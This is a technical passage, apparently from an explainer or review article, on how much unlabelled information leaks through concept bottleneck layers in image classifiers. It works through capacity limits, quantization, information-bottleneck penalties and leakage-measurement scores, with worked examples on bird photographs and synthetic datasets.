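| 10 coordinates | 0.58 times | 4.2% | 65% | 8.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
| 4,096 coordinates | 17 times | 12% | 28% | 6.0 bits | 4.0 bits |

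The difference arises because repeating a label across 410 coordinates instead of sending it in one does not reduce the error if the label's total signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. Capacity does rise when the same total power is spread over more coordinates, because a clever encoder could use the additional patterns to leak information. To keep the cap at 10 bits, a designer must therefore allow less total signal in the wide layer, which makes the labels harder to read.

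### Why better codes need longer messages

A 4% error rate in a channel with enough capacity for the label is consistent with information theory. Shannon proved that a sender can approach capacity with as few errors as desired, but the proof concerns long messages, in which the code spreads each bit over many uses of the channel and the noise averages out. *Finite-Blocklength Information Theory* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the classical limits assume infinitely long blocks, and that shorter blocks carry less at a given error rate.

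*Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024) describes an approximation for the rate that blocks of a finite length can achieve. For a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 and one block in a thousand decoded wrongly, it gives about 0.73 bits per use with blocks of 100 uses and 0.97 bits with blocks of 10,000. The rate approaches 1 bit per use as the block length grows without bound.

A concept layer normally uses each coordinate once per photograph. It could encode many photographs jointly, but then the value for one bird's wing would depend on the other birds in the batch. In a wide layer, the code can instead spread the labels over the layer's coordinates. The vector of 4,096 values has plenty of coordinates for this, but the code has only ten bits to work with.

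MIT OpenCourseWare's *Channel coding* shows that, however many coordinates are available, reliable transmission requires a total signal power of at least 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, times the noise power for each bit. Ten bits therefore need at least 13.86 times the noise power. The layer capped at 10 bits has 13.89 times, almost exactly the minimum. Even to come within about 2% of the minimum without many errors, a code has to carry more than 60,000 bits at once.

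A better code still helps somewhat. The course notes describe one that gives every possible message its own coordinate and puts all the signal there, so ten labels take 1,024 coordinates, one for each combination. With the power available under the 10-bit cap, a reader who picks the coordinate with the highest value gets all ten labels right about 68% of the time, compared with 28% for repetition. But a wrong pick gets about half the labels wrong, so the error rate per label is 16%, compared with 12% for repetition.

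This code would also make the layer harder to use, because no coordinate would stand for "striped wing". A user who wanted to change that one label would have to move the signal to a different coordinate. Repetition wastes capacity, but each of its coordinates keeps a single meaning.

### Dropout as a limit

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units, usually only during training. In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) treat it as noise that erases a fraction D of a layer's units. They estimate that dropout reduces a layer's capacity from C to about C(1 − D). For 112 yes-or-no values and a dropout rate of one half, that is about 56 bits.

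Repeating dropout in later layers may not reduce the capacity much further. Without redundancy, about C(1 − D)^N would survive N layers, or 3% of the original capacity after five layers with a dropout rate of one half. But a network can learn to spread information over several units so that the remaining units still contain it. Marshall and Kirchner trained a network to reproduce its input and found that the information did not decay exponentially with depth. A guarantee therefore has to use the higher figure, C(1 − D).

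Dropout does not cap leakage through unrounded values. A value that isn't dropped keeps all its digits, so a layer with unlimited capacity still has unlimited capacity. Networks also normally switch dropout off when making predictions, so it imposes no limit then.

Lockhart and colleagues also tested dropout without rounding. They kept it on at prediction time and averaged the soft scores from many runs. Accuracy fell only from 86% to 84% on their four-cluster task and from 67% to 65% on the digit task, so dropout alone removed little of the leak.

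Rounding each prediction before averaging kept accuracy at chance on both tasks, and it also puts a guaranteed cap on leakage. The average of n yes-or-no predictions has only n + 1 possible values, so it can carry at most log₂(n + 1) bits. For 100 runs, that is 6.7 bits per concept. This is much more than is needed to encode a balanced label, so the cap does not imply the chance-level accuracy.

### A finite set of codes

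If a layer can output only K different codes, its rate is at most log₂ K bits. This limit holds without added noise or assumptions about signal power. Almudévar and colleagues describe rounding concepts to yes or no as an ad hoc information bottleneck of this kind.

Vector quantization applies the same idea to vectors. As *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) explains, the network keeps a list of code vectors, called a codebook, and replaces each vector it computes with the nearest one. A codebook of 1,024 vectors limits each vector to 10 bits, however many coordinates it has. Image models usually apply this limit to each position in the image separately, so 196 positions would allow 1,960 bits in total.

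Unlike a Gaussian channel, a finite set of codes can use its entire capacity without errors in a single pass. If a layer with 1,024 codes transmits ten independent, balanced labels perfectly, the labels fill all 10 bits and leakage must be zero. If each label instead applied to a tenth of inputs, the labels would account for 4.7 bits, and the capacity bound would allow up to 5.3 bits of leakage. An encoder that transmitted these labels perfectly would still leak nothing, because it would send the same code for all inputs with the same labels, but we would have to know the encoder to conclude this, since the bound doesn't show it.

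If each of the 200 bird species had a different combination of attributes, 200 codes would be enough. The cap would be 7.6 bits, and the labels could use all of them if the species were equally common. But each code would in effect stand for one species, so the layer would be a species classifier with a list of attributes attached to each answer.

A finite alphabet also limits what an observer can guess. With 1,024 codes, an observer who guesses which photograph produced each code can be right for at most 1,024 of the 11,788 bird photographs, or 8.7%. A noisy layer with a capacity of 10 bits gives a weaker guarantee because it caps only the average number of bits.

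Larger networks often combine several codebooks. *iEEG Can Help EEG* (2026), which analyses recordings of brain activity, uses M codebooks in turn, each encoding what the previous ones missed. If each codebook has K entries, each vector can carry at most M log₂ K bits, so four codebooks of 256 entries would allow 32 bits. A network may use only some of its entries, which is called codebook collapse. The real rate is then lower, but the guaranteed cap stays the same unless the designer removes the unused entries.

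A codebook caps the information that reaches later layers only if those layers receive one of its codes. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that splits each vector into S segments and has a codebook of N entries for each segment, which allows N^S combinations. But the model's next-concept predictor outputs a weighted average of the entries. Because the weights can vary continuously, the output can take values outside those N^S combinations and can carry more than S log₂ N bits.

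### Fixed vectors for each concept

Concept embedding models leak partly because they compute a new vector for each concept from every photograph. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Benign Leakage in Static Concept Embedding Models* uses vector quantization to replace these with vectors that do not change with the input at prediction time. The model learns them from yes-or-no concept labels. The paper argues that fixing the vectors makes them "leakage-resistant" in theory and reports experiments that support the claim.

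The resistance comes from the small number of possible vectors. If "striped wing" has one vector for present and another for absent, the vector can carry at most 1 bit, however many coordinates it has. Its coordinates cannot hold traces of the background, as those of a newly computed vector can. But the photograph determines which vector the model selects, so the selections can leak as much as hard concept values can. "Leakage-resistant" therefore describes the contents of each vector and does not imply that I(X;Z|C) is zero.

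The paper's method then lets some information back in, because the named concepts don't capture everything in the input and a model restricted to them may predict less accurately. The model adds input information to the fixed vectors through a dot-product projection, and a training objective based on two information bottlenecks controls the amount. The paper calls the result "benign leakage" because it largely preserves the model's readability and its response to interventions. The paper reports accuracy that matches or exceeds that of the best existing methods.

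A dot product between an input's representation and a fixed vector is a real number, so it can carry a lot of information unless the model rounds it or adds noise under a power limit. A training objective can reduce how much information the network sends through that number, but it does not cap how much the number could carry.

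## How much leakage does information bottleneck training remove?

A capacity limit restricts label information and other information alike. A training loss can be more selective by penalising the encoder for information that the labels do not contain. These methods build on the information bottleneck, which is two decades older than concept bottleneck models.

### A second variable defines what matters

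Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, looked for the shortest description of a signal that keeps what matters about it. A transcript of speech takes far fewer bits than the sound, but it is a good summary only if the words are what matters, and not the speaker's identity. A second variable therefore has to define what is relevant. Here that variable is the labels C, and the method chooses the encoder p(z|x) that minimises

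I(X;Z) − β I(Z;C).

The first term is the rate and the second is the labelled rate. The weight β is the number of bits of rate the designer will accept for one labelled bit. If β is zero, the best encoder gives every photograph the same code. As β grows, the best encoder keeps finer detail. Tishby and colleagues write that this trade-off has no single right solution, so the designer has to choose β.

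In the earlier example, annotators call four equally common kinds of photograph striped with probability 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.9. A layer that transmits the kind has a rate of 2 bits and a labelled rate of 0.280 bits. If the two middle kinds share a code, the rate falls to 1.5 bits and the labelled rate to 0.266 bits. Sharing the code removes half a bit of rate but only 0.0145 labelled bits, so it improves the objective whenever β is below about 34. It also cuts leakage from 1.72 to 1.23 bits.

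Tishby and colleagues prove that the exact solution follows the same pattern, with the best encoder favouring codes whose label probabilities are close to the photograph's own. Photographs with nearly the same label probabilities therefore tend to share codes, even if they differ in other ways.

If β is too small, the best layer transmits nothing. When one label in ten is wrong, the strong data-processing inequality limits the labelled rate to 64% of the rate. Each labelled bit therefore requires at least 1.56 bits of rate, so no encoder does better than a constant when β is below 1.56.

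### Replacing two unknown distributions

Both terms of the objective depend on the joint distribution of signals and labels. Tishby and colleagues assume that this distribution is known, but it is unknown for photographs. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) replaced each unknown distribution with an approximation that a network can compute. They used the task's answer as the relevant variable, but the derivation is the same for concept labels.

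The labelled rate depends on p(c|z), the true probability of each label given the layer's output. A second network supplies an estimate, q(c|z). An estimate can never predict the labels better on average than the true probabilities do, so

I(Z;C) ≥ H(C) − average of [−log₂ q(c|z)].

The averaged quantity is the ordinary concept loss. The data determines H(C), so lowering the concept loss raises a lower bound on the labelled rate.

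The rate depends on p(z), the distribution of the layer's outputs over all photographs. Alemi and colleagues replaced it with a fixed reference distribution r(z), which gives

I(X;Z) ≤ average of D[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)].

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log₂[p(z|x)/r(z)] over the outputs that the photograph produces. A divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The bound exceeds the true rate by exactly D[p(z) ‖ r(z)], so it equals the true rate when the reference r(z) matches the real output distribution p(z).

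The resulting loss is

concept loss + w × average of D[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)],

where w takes the place of 1/β, so a larger w means more compression. To train the encoder by gradient descent, Alemi and colleagues had it compute a mean and a noise level for each photograph. The layer's output is the mean plus random Gaussian noise of that size.

The method was tested on handwritten digits, using a bottleneck of 256 values. An ordinary network misread 1.38% of the test images, while one trained with the method at w = 0.001 misread 1.13%. The error rose sharply once w exceeded about 0.01, because the rate had dropped below log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which is too little to tell ten digits apart.

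The most accurate networks transmitted an estimated 10 to 100 bits, roughly, well above the 3.3 bits needed to identify a digit. This estimate is an upper bound, so the true surplus may have been smaller, but these networks were not shown to be free of it. When w was close to zero, training drove the noise towards zero, which removed the limit on how much information the layer could carry.

### Penalising the rate or only the leakage

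The loss of Alemi and colleagues penalises label information along with everything else. Because the rate is the labelled rate plus the leakage, the original objective can be rewritten as

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;C) = I(X;Z|C) − (β − 1) I(Z;C).

Fischer uses this identity to show that penalising the whole rate and penalising only the leakage are the same objective with different weights. If a labelled bit earns 1 and every bit of rate costs w, then each labelled bit earns 1 − w after its own cost. This is equivalent to a penalty on leakage alone with a weight of w/(1 − w):

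| Weight on the whole rate | Equivalent weight on leakage alone |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

When training penalizes all the information a layer carries about the photograph, the penalty on a labelled bit equals its reward at a weight of 1, and above 1 a constant layer is best. Penalizing only leakage sets no such limit on the weight if the photograph determines the labels, because the encoder can then pass on every label without any penalty. There is a limit when the labels are uncertain. For example, if one label in ten is wrong, each labelled bit comes with at least 0.5625 bits of leakage, so a constant layer is best whenever the weight on leakage exceeds 1/0.5625, or about 1.78.

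The two penalties also differ in how well a network can estimate them. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020) replaces the single reference r(z) with a separate reference q(z|c) for each label and shows that this gives a tighter bound on leakage.

Suppose a coordinate sends only +3 for striped wings and −3 for unstriped ones, with unit noise. Its leakage is zero and its true rate is 0.994 bits. If the reference is a standard Gaussian centred on zero, as in the digit experiment, the whole-rate penalty for this coordinate is 6.5 bits. The encoder can reduce the penalty by moving both levels towards zero, but this makes the label harder to read. If each label has its own reference, centred on +3 for striped and −3 for unstriped, the penalty is zero and the levels can stay where they are.

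A leakage estimate is also easier to interpret than a rate. As Fischer points out, an observed rate doesn't show how much more the layer could be compressed without losing label information, whereas zero leakage means there is nothing more to remove.

Fischer and Alemi trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 with different penalties on leakage, treating the class of each photograph as its label. The networks that trained successfully reached 93.9% to 95.1% accuracy, compared with 94.4% for an ordinary network. Those with a penalty weight above about 0.37 fell to chance accuracy, which the researchers attribute to the networks being too small for such a strong penalty. A mild penalty therefore barely reduced accuracy when the label was also what the network was trained to predict.

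Fischer and Alemi added noise to these networks only during training. For predictions, they used the encoder's exact output, so the bound the networks were trained to reduce no longer limited what the layer passed on.

### How a minimal concept bottleneck model works

Almudévar and colleagues apply the leakage penalty to each concept separately. Their Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model has the two halves of an ordinary concept bottleneck model and one further part, which predicts the bottleneck from the labels:

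1. The encoder computes a number f_j(x) for each concept j, and the network adds independent Gaussian noise to obtain the coordinate Z_j.
2. One head predicts the label C_j from Z_j. This is the usual concept loss.
3. Another head works in the opposite direction and predicts Z_j from C_j. Its prediction is a Gaussian distribution q(z_j|c_j) centred on a target g_j(c_j).
4. The penalty is the divergence between the coordinate's actual distribution for a photograph and the distribution predicted from its label. A weight γ sets how much this penalty counts beside the task and concept losses.

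The third step predicts the same distribution for any two photographs with the same label. The penalty therefore pushes the encoder to encode them the same way, which is the condition for zero leakage.

The average penalty is an upper bound on the coordinate's leakage. The proof has three steps.

1. For someone who has the photograph, its label adds nothing about Z_j. The leakage I(X;Z_j|C_j) is therefore the average of log₂ p(z_j|x)/p(z_j|c_j).
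2. The true distribution p(z_j|c_j) is unknown, because it mixes the outputs for every photograph with that label. Replacing it with the prediction q(z_j|c_j) changes the average by D[p(z_j|c_j) ‖ q(z_j|c_j)], averaged over labels.
3. That divergence can't be negative, so the replacement can only raise the average:

I(X;Z_j|C_j) ≤ average of D[p(z_j|x) ‖ q(z_j|c_j)].

Inaccuracy in the head that predicts Z_j loosens the bound but does not invalidate it.

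Both distributions in the penalty are Gaussian, so the divergence has a simple formula. If the encoder's noise has variance σ² and the predicted distribution has variance s², then, in natural units (nats),

D = ln(s/σ) + (σ² + (f_j(x) − g_j(c_j))²) / 2s² − ½.

When both variances are 1, the logarithm is zero and the two halves cancel, leaving

D = ½ (f_j(x) − g_j(c_j))².

A nat is 1.44 bits, which gives the earlier bound of 0.72 times the mean squared deviation. In practice, the penalty is an ordinary squared error that pulls each concept value towards a fixed number for "yes" or "no".

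### Small deviations add up

Suppose the mean squared deviation is 0.1 for every coordinate, which means a typical deviation of about 0.3 from targets of +3 and −3. Each coordinate can then leak at most 0.072 bits. Because the coordinates have independent noise, these limits add up, so 112 concepts can leak at most about 8.1 bits, which is more than the 7.64 bits needed to identify one of 200 bird species.

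The bound permits a leak of this size, but no one has observed one in an experiment. The capacity formula for a signal power of 0.1 and unit noise gives almost the same total, 7.7 bits for the whole layer, so the figure is not just a result of a loose bound.

An encoder could use much of this allowance. Suppose each photograph comes from one of 200 locations. The encoder could mark the location by moving one coordinate 3.35 above or below its target and leaving the other 111 on target. With 112 coordinates and two directions, there are 224 possible marks, enough to give each location its own. The squared deviation would be 11.2 for the moved coordinate and zero for the rest, an average of 0.1. Someone who knows the labels, and therefore the targets, could look for the coordinate furthest from its target. Despite the noise, this would give the right location about 70% of the time. The code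 would disturb at most one of the 112 concepts in any photograph, so concept accuracy would hardly change.

Guaranteeing less than 1 bit of leakage for the whole layer would require a mean squared deviation below 0.0124, which corresponds to a typical deviation of 0.11. Adding concepts tightens this requirement, because the same 1-bit limit has to cover more coordinates.

### Uncertain labels keep the penalty above zero

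Meeting such a requirement is hard when the photograph doesn't determine the label. Suppose the chance that annotators call a wing striped is p. The encoder has to produce its number without knowing which label the annotators chose. With targets of +3 and −3, the output with the lowest expected squared deviation is the average target,

3p − 3(1 − p) = 3(2p − 1),

and the remaining mean squared deviation is 36p(1 − p). For a photograph with p = 0.9, the best output is 2.4 and the remaining deviation is 3.24, which puts the bound at 2.3 bits. No penalty weight can lower it further while the targets stay fixed.

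In this case the bound is much larger than the leakage. If half of the photographs have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1, the coordinate can leak at most 0.47 bits. But the formula also shows that when labels are uncertain, a strong penalty pushes the encoder to output a rescaled version of the label probability, which itself leaks. For the four kinds of photograph with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the outputs would be −2.4, −0.6, 0.6 and 2.4. The noise hides some of the differences between these outputs, but the penalty does not remove them.

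Encoder mistakes also loosen the bound. If the photograph determines the label but the encoder outputs the wrong target 4% of the time, the mean squared deviation is 0.04 × 36 = 1.44. The bound is then 1.04 bits, although the encoder leaks at most 0.24 bits.

### Results on synthetic images and photographs

Almudévar and colleagues tested their model on five datasets, including two sets of synthetic images, CIFAR-10 and the bird photographs. They deliberately gave the models incomplete concept sets, such as 12 of the 27 attribute groups for the birds. This left some features that mattered for the task unlabelled, and the researchers estimated how much of the uncertainty about those features the layer removed.

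The results differed sharply between CIFAR-10 and MPI3D, a set of images of a robot arm holding an object. The table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck model with the minimal model at its strictest setting.

| Dataset | Model | Uncertainty removed about unlabelled task features | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | Ordinary | 28.1% | 99.9% |
| MPI3D | Minimal | 0.0% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 18.5% | 73.8% |
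| CIFAR-10 | Minimal | 17.6% | 70.5% |

On MPI3D, the penalty removed all the leakage the researchers could detect, and accuracy fell by 75 percentage points. The ordinary model's near-perfect accuracy had evidently depended on features its labels did not name. Its bottleneck had reduced uncertainty about those features by only 28.1%, so a modest amount of leakage can account for most of a model's performance if the task needs the leaked information.

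On CIFAR-10, the penalty removed about one-twentieth of the measured surplus, and accuracy fell by 3.3 points. The paper acknowledges this difficulty, which probably arises because the encoder has to map very different photographs to the same target. Synthetic images vary only in a few known factors, and a network can learn to ignore the unlabelled ones exactly. Natural photographs vary in far more ways, and the encoder often can't be sure of the label. Its remaining deviations from the target then depend on the photograph and carry information about it.

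The drop in CIFAR-10 accuracy is harder to interpret. The small part of the surplus that disappeared may have been especially useful, or the noise and the squared error may have made the concept values less useful in some other way, without removing much that the measure detects.

### Better accuracy with a penalty on the whole rate

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi et al., 2026) reports a much better trade-off. Penalising all the information that the concept layer carries about the input, I(X;Z), usually improved task accuracy.

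Their networks compute a mean and a noise level for each concept's logit. The researchers derived two versions of the penalty. One replaces the rate with entropies and requires estimating the entropy of the concept values. The other estimates the rate directly by comparing each concept value's probability given its own photograph with its probability across a random batch. The researchers added both versions to six kinds of concept bottleneck model and trained them on the birds, on AwA2 (photographs of 50 animal species) and on aPY (32 classes of everyday objects and animals).

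| Dataset and model | Accuracy without the penalty | With the entropy version | With the direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, soft joint | 70.8% | 72.7% | 72.6% |
| Birds, hard independent | 64.4% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| AwA2, soft joint | 87.6% | 87.8% | 87.4% |
| AwA2, hard independent | 83.6% | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| aPY, soft joint | 79.7% | 85.0% | 86.0% |

The penalised models consistently outperformed the originals in species accuracy on the birds, but several lost up to 1.3 points on AwA2, contrary to the abstract's claim of consistent improvement. On aPY, the soft joint model came close to the 86.6% achieved by a network without concepts.

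The penalised models also responded better to interventions. On the birds, the penalty raised the soft joint model's average accuracy over a series of corrections from 54% to about 65%. Ordinary soft joint models lost accuracy partway through such a series, whereas the penalised ones improved steadily.

Galliamov and colleagues measured leakage with two scores. The oracle impurity score compares how well each concept value predicts the other concepts with how well the true labels predict one another, and 0 means the two match. Information bottleneck training lowered this score from 4.7 to 2.0 for the soft joint model on birds. The niche impurity score measures how well a concept can be predicted from coordinates that should have little to do with it, and 50 means those coordinates contain no information about the concept. This score fell from 66 to 62.

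Both scores cover only labelled concepts, so they can miss information about an unlabelled background, as can those of Parisini and colleagues. The results are therefore good evidence that the penalty reduces mixing between concepts, but they provide little evidence about I(X;Z|C) for the whole layer.

### Did the penalty compress anything?

The researchers' measurements give reason to doubt that the gains came from removing information. In the soft joint model, the estimated rate was higher with the penalty than without it. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model compresses too much and discards features needed for the task, while the penalised model first learns to keep more of them. The estimated rate did fall with the penalty in a different architecture, which represents each concept by a vector.

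The strength of the penalty also made little difference. As its weight rose from 0.10 to 0.90, species accuracy on the birds stayed between 72.2% and 72.9%, compared with 70.8% for the original model. If removing surplus information caused the improvement, a ninefold change in weight should have had a clearer effect. The penalised models also add learned noise to their concept values, which the original soft joint model does not. This noise alone might explain part of the gain, but the comparison did not include a model with the noise but no penalty to test this.

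Longer training raised accuracy more than the penalty did. The main experiments trained the soft joint model for 100 passes through the bird data. With 1,000 passes, its accuracy without the penalty rose from 70.8% to 79.5%, and its accuracy with the penalty reached between 80.6% and 81.0%. The penalty's advantage therefore shrank from nearly 2 points to between 1.1 and 1.5.

### Why one penalty costs accuracy and another improves it

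The results of Almudévar and Galliamov and their colleagues are compatible because the two groups tested different things.

The two studies used different concept sets. Galliamov and colleagues kept all 112 bird concepts, and these species-wide labels nearly determine the species. A layer that transmitted only those labels could still predict the species well, so removing other information need not harm the task. Almudévar and colleagues withheld features that the task needed, so a layer without leakage can be only as accurate as the remaining labels allow.

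Galliamov and colleagues also found some evidence that the penalty reduces leakage. They replaced some of the bird concepts with random ones and again averaged accuracy over a series of interventions. With 32 random concepts, the penalised soft joint models were still more accurate than the original model, at 51% to 53% against 46%. With 64, they were less accurate, at 29% to 31% against 32%. This reversal would be expected if the original model leaked more and could use the leaked information when the labels became uninformative, but the gap at 64 is small and the paper gives no error margins for it.

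The amount of compression also differed. Mild noise can reduce a network's memorisation of training-image details that do not help with new images, while a strong penalty also removes details that do help. The handwritten-digit experiment of Alemi and colleagues shows both effects in one network, with fewer errors under a mild penalty and a collapse under a strong one. The strictest minimal model on MPI3D clearly lost useful details. The soft joint model of Galliamov and colleagues, whose estimated rate went up, probably just memorised fewer unhelpful ones.

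A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a bottleneck has stopped leaking. If the labels omit information the task needs, the gain may even be a reason to check for leakage.

### What the penalty weight can guarantee

Alemi and colleagues begin with a strict limit on the encoder's rate, set in bits. They then replace the limit with a weighted penalty, because gradient descent can minimise a penalty easily. A 10-bit limit means the same thing on every dataset, but a penalty weight lets the designer set only how strongly training discourages each bit. How many bits remain depends on the data, the network and how well the optimisation works. The results on MPI3D and CIFAR-10 show how much the outcomes can differ.

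A designer can still get a bound by measuring the average penalty after training. The bound holds for the distribution used to compute that average, whatever the training method.

In practice, the designer can only estimate the mean squared deviation from a sample. Suppose the network clips each encoder output to between −3 and +3 before adding noise, so that no squared deviation can exceed 36. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to lie from the true mean, then gives a margin of error of 0.58 for the 5,794 test photographs of birds at 95% confidence. A measured mean of 0.1 would therefore guarantee only that the true mean is below 0.68. A mean of 0.68 allows about 55 bits of leakage across 112 concepts, compared with 8.1 bits for a mean of 0.1. Inequalities that use the variance of the deviations can give a narrower margin when that variance is small. Without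 clipping, a rare photograph could have an arbitrarily large deviation, and no finite sample would give a guarantee of this kind.

The bound also has to be remeasured when the data change. If photographs from a new region raise the mean squared deviation from 0.1 to 1, the bound for the layer rises from 8.1 to 81 bits, even though the network's weights have not changed.

The noise has to stay on when the model is in use, because without it a small squared deviation no longer limits the number of bits the bottleneck can transmit.

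## Can measurement show that a bottleneck leaks nothing?

Most published networks have neither added noise nor a penalty on leakage, so researchers estimate their leakage from samples of inputs, labels and bottleneck values. These estimates can reveal a leak, but a low estimate doesn't show that the bottleneck leaks nothing.

### Training a classifier to find a leak

Suppose a researcher suspects that a layer reveals an unlabelled attribute S, such as water in the background. The researcher can record S for each photograph and train a classifier to predict it from the bottleneck values and the labels together. The labels have to be included because they may themselves say something about S (webbed feet make water more likely). The aim is to estimate

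I(S;Z|C) = H(S|C) − H(S|Z,C),

the number of bits that the layer adds about S for someone who knows the labels. This can't exceed the total leakage, I(X;Z|C), because the layer gets its information about S only from the photograph.

On new photographs, the classifier's expected cross-entropy is at least H(S|Z,C). A researcher who knows H(S|C) can therefore subtract the measured cross-entropy from it to get a lower bound on leakage, apart from sampling error. For example, if half of the photographs with each label have water in the background, H(S|C) is 1 bit. If the classifier's average cross-entropy is 0.3 bits, the layer leaks at least 0.7 bits.

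A classifier that does no better than guessing gives a lower bound of zero, but the layer may be leaking something else. In the artificial world of sixteen photographs, suppose the layer passes on the wing, the beak and one more bit, which is 1 when exactly one of "yellow legs" and "water" is true. The layer leaks 1 bit, yet even a perfect classifier could not predict the legs or the water on its own better than chance. To find the leak, the researcher would have to test for the combination. Even this world has 65,536 possible yes-or-no attributes, one for each way of labelling the sixteen photographs.

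The classifier may also have learned from the wrong examples. *Measuring What Matters* gives an example with drawings of fictional robots that have ten types of foot, five pointed and five flat. Only six types appeared in training, and each of those had its own concept. A robot with one of the other four types is labelled "no" for all six concepts, so its labels don't show whether its feet are pointed or flat.

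The researchers tested whether a concept embedding model still carried this information. They trained two simple classifiers to predict the foot shape from the model's concept vectors and tested both on robots with the four new types of foot.

| Run | Classifier trained on robots with new foot types | Classifier trained on the model's training robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 89.9% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 57.6% |
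| 3 | 100.0% | 29.6% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 47.5% |

Half of these robots have pointed feet, so an accuracy of 99.4% requires at least 0.95 bits of information that is not in the labels. A researcher with only the second classifier would have found almost no leakage in runs 2 and 4. In run 3, that classifier was right only 30% of the time, so reversing its answers would have raised its accuracy to 70%.

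### Task leakage from two classifiers

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* applies the same idea to the task, estimating

I(Y;Z|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Z,C).

Neither entropy is known, so the method trains two classifiers to predict the task. One receives only the labels, and the other also receives the bottleneck values. The estimate is the first classifier's loss minus the second's.

This difference is no longer a lower bound, because each loss tends to exceed the entropy it estimates by an unknown amount. Suppose the true entropies are 1.0 and 0.8 bits, so the task leakage is 0.2 bits. Losses of 1.02 and 1.10 would give an estimate of −0.08 bits, although true leakage can't be negative. If the first classifier were poor and the second better, losses of 1.5 and 0.9 would give 0.6 bits, three times the true value. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement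 of Mutual Information*, note that a difference of two such losses guarantees neither an upper nor a lower bound.

The researchers validated their measure on artificial data in which each example had 500 or 2,500 random features. The first b features determined the labels, with some noise, and the others supplied the leak. They constructed the bottleneck values directly instead of training a network. Raising b left fewer features to leak, so the estimate should fall. They tried 30 values of b in each setting, with 500 to 10,000 examples, 50 or 200 concepts and two levels of noise.

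The estimate fell in nearly every setting, but how reliably it fell depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, gave the clearest trend. A neural network with one hidden layer gave erratic estimates when the data were noisy. Random forests, which average many separate trees, often gave negative estimates that barely changed with the amount of leakage. In a preliminary test on jointly trained concept bottleneck models, the estimate fell as the weight on the concept loss rose, as expected.

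These tests check whether the estimate moves in the right direction, not whether it gives the right number of bits, so they can't show how much leakage might remain when the estimate is zero.

### Comparing learned concepts with true ones

Parisini and colleagues avoid conditioning on the whole set of labels. Their concepts-task score measures how much more a concept's value Z_j reveals about the task than its true label C_j does, as a share of the task's entropy:

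max(0, [I(Z_j;Y) − I(C_j;Y)] / H(Y)).

Their interconcept score measures how much more two concept values reveal about each other than their labels do:

max(0, I(Z_i;Z_j) / √(H(Z_i)H(Z_j)) − I(C_i;C_j) / √(H(C_i)H(C_j))).

Both lie between 0 and 1. A model's overall scores are the averages over all concepts and over all pairs of different concepts.

Suppose each combination of wing, beak and legs in the artificial world is a separate species. The eight species are equally likely, so their entropy is 3 bits, and the wing label supplies 1 of those bits. If the wing value also encodes the legs, it supplies 2 bits, and its concepts-task score is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. If the wing value encodes the beak instead of the legs, that score is still 0.33, but the wing value also shares 1 bit with the beak value. The wing and beak labels share no bits, so the interconcept score for the pair is 1/√(2 × 1),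 or 0.71.

We saw earlier that both scores miss a leak about the background, because the background is unrelated to the task and the other concepts. They can also miss information that the task needs, because each covers only one or two concepts at a time. Suppose the sign of the wing value gives the wing, and its size gives the background. The sign of the beak value gives the beak, and its size shows whether exactly one of "yellow legs" and "water" is true. Neither value alone reveals anything about the legs, and the two values are independent, so both scores are zero. But the two sizes together determine the legs, so the next layer can identify every species. The layer leaks 2 bits, and 1 of them is task leakage. The two-classifier method could find that bit, because its second classifier receives the whole layer.

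### How well the scores predict interventions

Parisini and colleagues checked their scores against what happens when a user sets every concept to its true value. Their intervention score is the accuracy of a task head trained on true labels minus the accuracy of the model's own head after these corrections. A high score means the model's head relied on something other than the true concepts.

In one comparison, two models had perfect concept and task accuracy. After every concept was set to its true value, one matched the reference head and the other fell 67 percentage points short. The new scores clearly distinguished the two models, but the older oracle impurity score varied too much to do so.

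The researchers then trained many models and calculated how strongly each score correlated with the intervention score.

| Data | Concepts-task score | Interconcept score | Oracle impurity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |
| Six synthetic datasets | 0.54 to 0.84 | 0.48 to 0.86 | 0.27 to 0.82 |

The correlation was statistically significant on all eight datasets for the concepts-task score, on five for the interconcept score and on three for the older score. This supports Parisini and colleagues' claim that their scores outperform existing ones. But a correlation of 0.72 accounts for only about half of the variation between models, and one of 0.49 for about a quarter.

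Another limit of the benchmark, which the researchers acknowledge, is that good performance after interventions doesn't rule out leakage, although poor performance always indicates it. A score can therefore predict this performance well and be low for a model that leaks.

Both scores were close to zero for hard models, as another check required. But hard models can leak through their mistakes, so these models probably did leak despite their near-zero scores.

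The estimates also have technical problems. Parisini and colleagues estimate mutual information from the distances between neighbouring data points, and the error depends on the number of dimensions, so they can't subtract an estimate for a single label from an estimate for a vector. For concept embedding models, they therefore drop the comparison with true labels and only compare models with one another.

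The oracle impurity score requires a separate small network for each ordered pair of concepts, or 12,432 networks for the 112 bird concepts. The score changed considerably when the researchers recalculated it for the same model, and it was well above zero even for hard models. The related niche impurity score was very high for hard models and seemed to fall as leakage rose. Galliamov and colleagues used these two scores to show that information bottleneck training reduces leakage, so their evidence is weaker than it appears.

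### Near-zero scores for a model that bypasses its concepts

*Measuring What Matters* calculated both newer scores for four kinds of model, all trained on the robots with six labelled types of foot. The figures come from a single run of each model.

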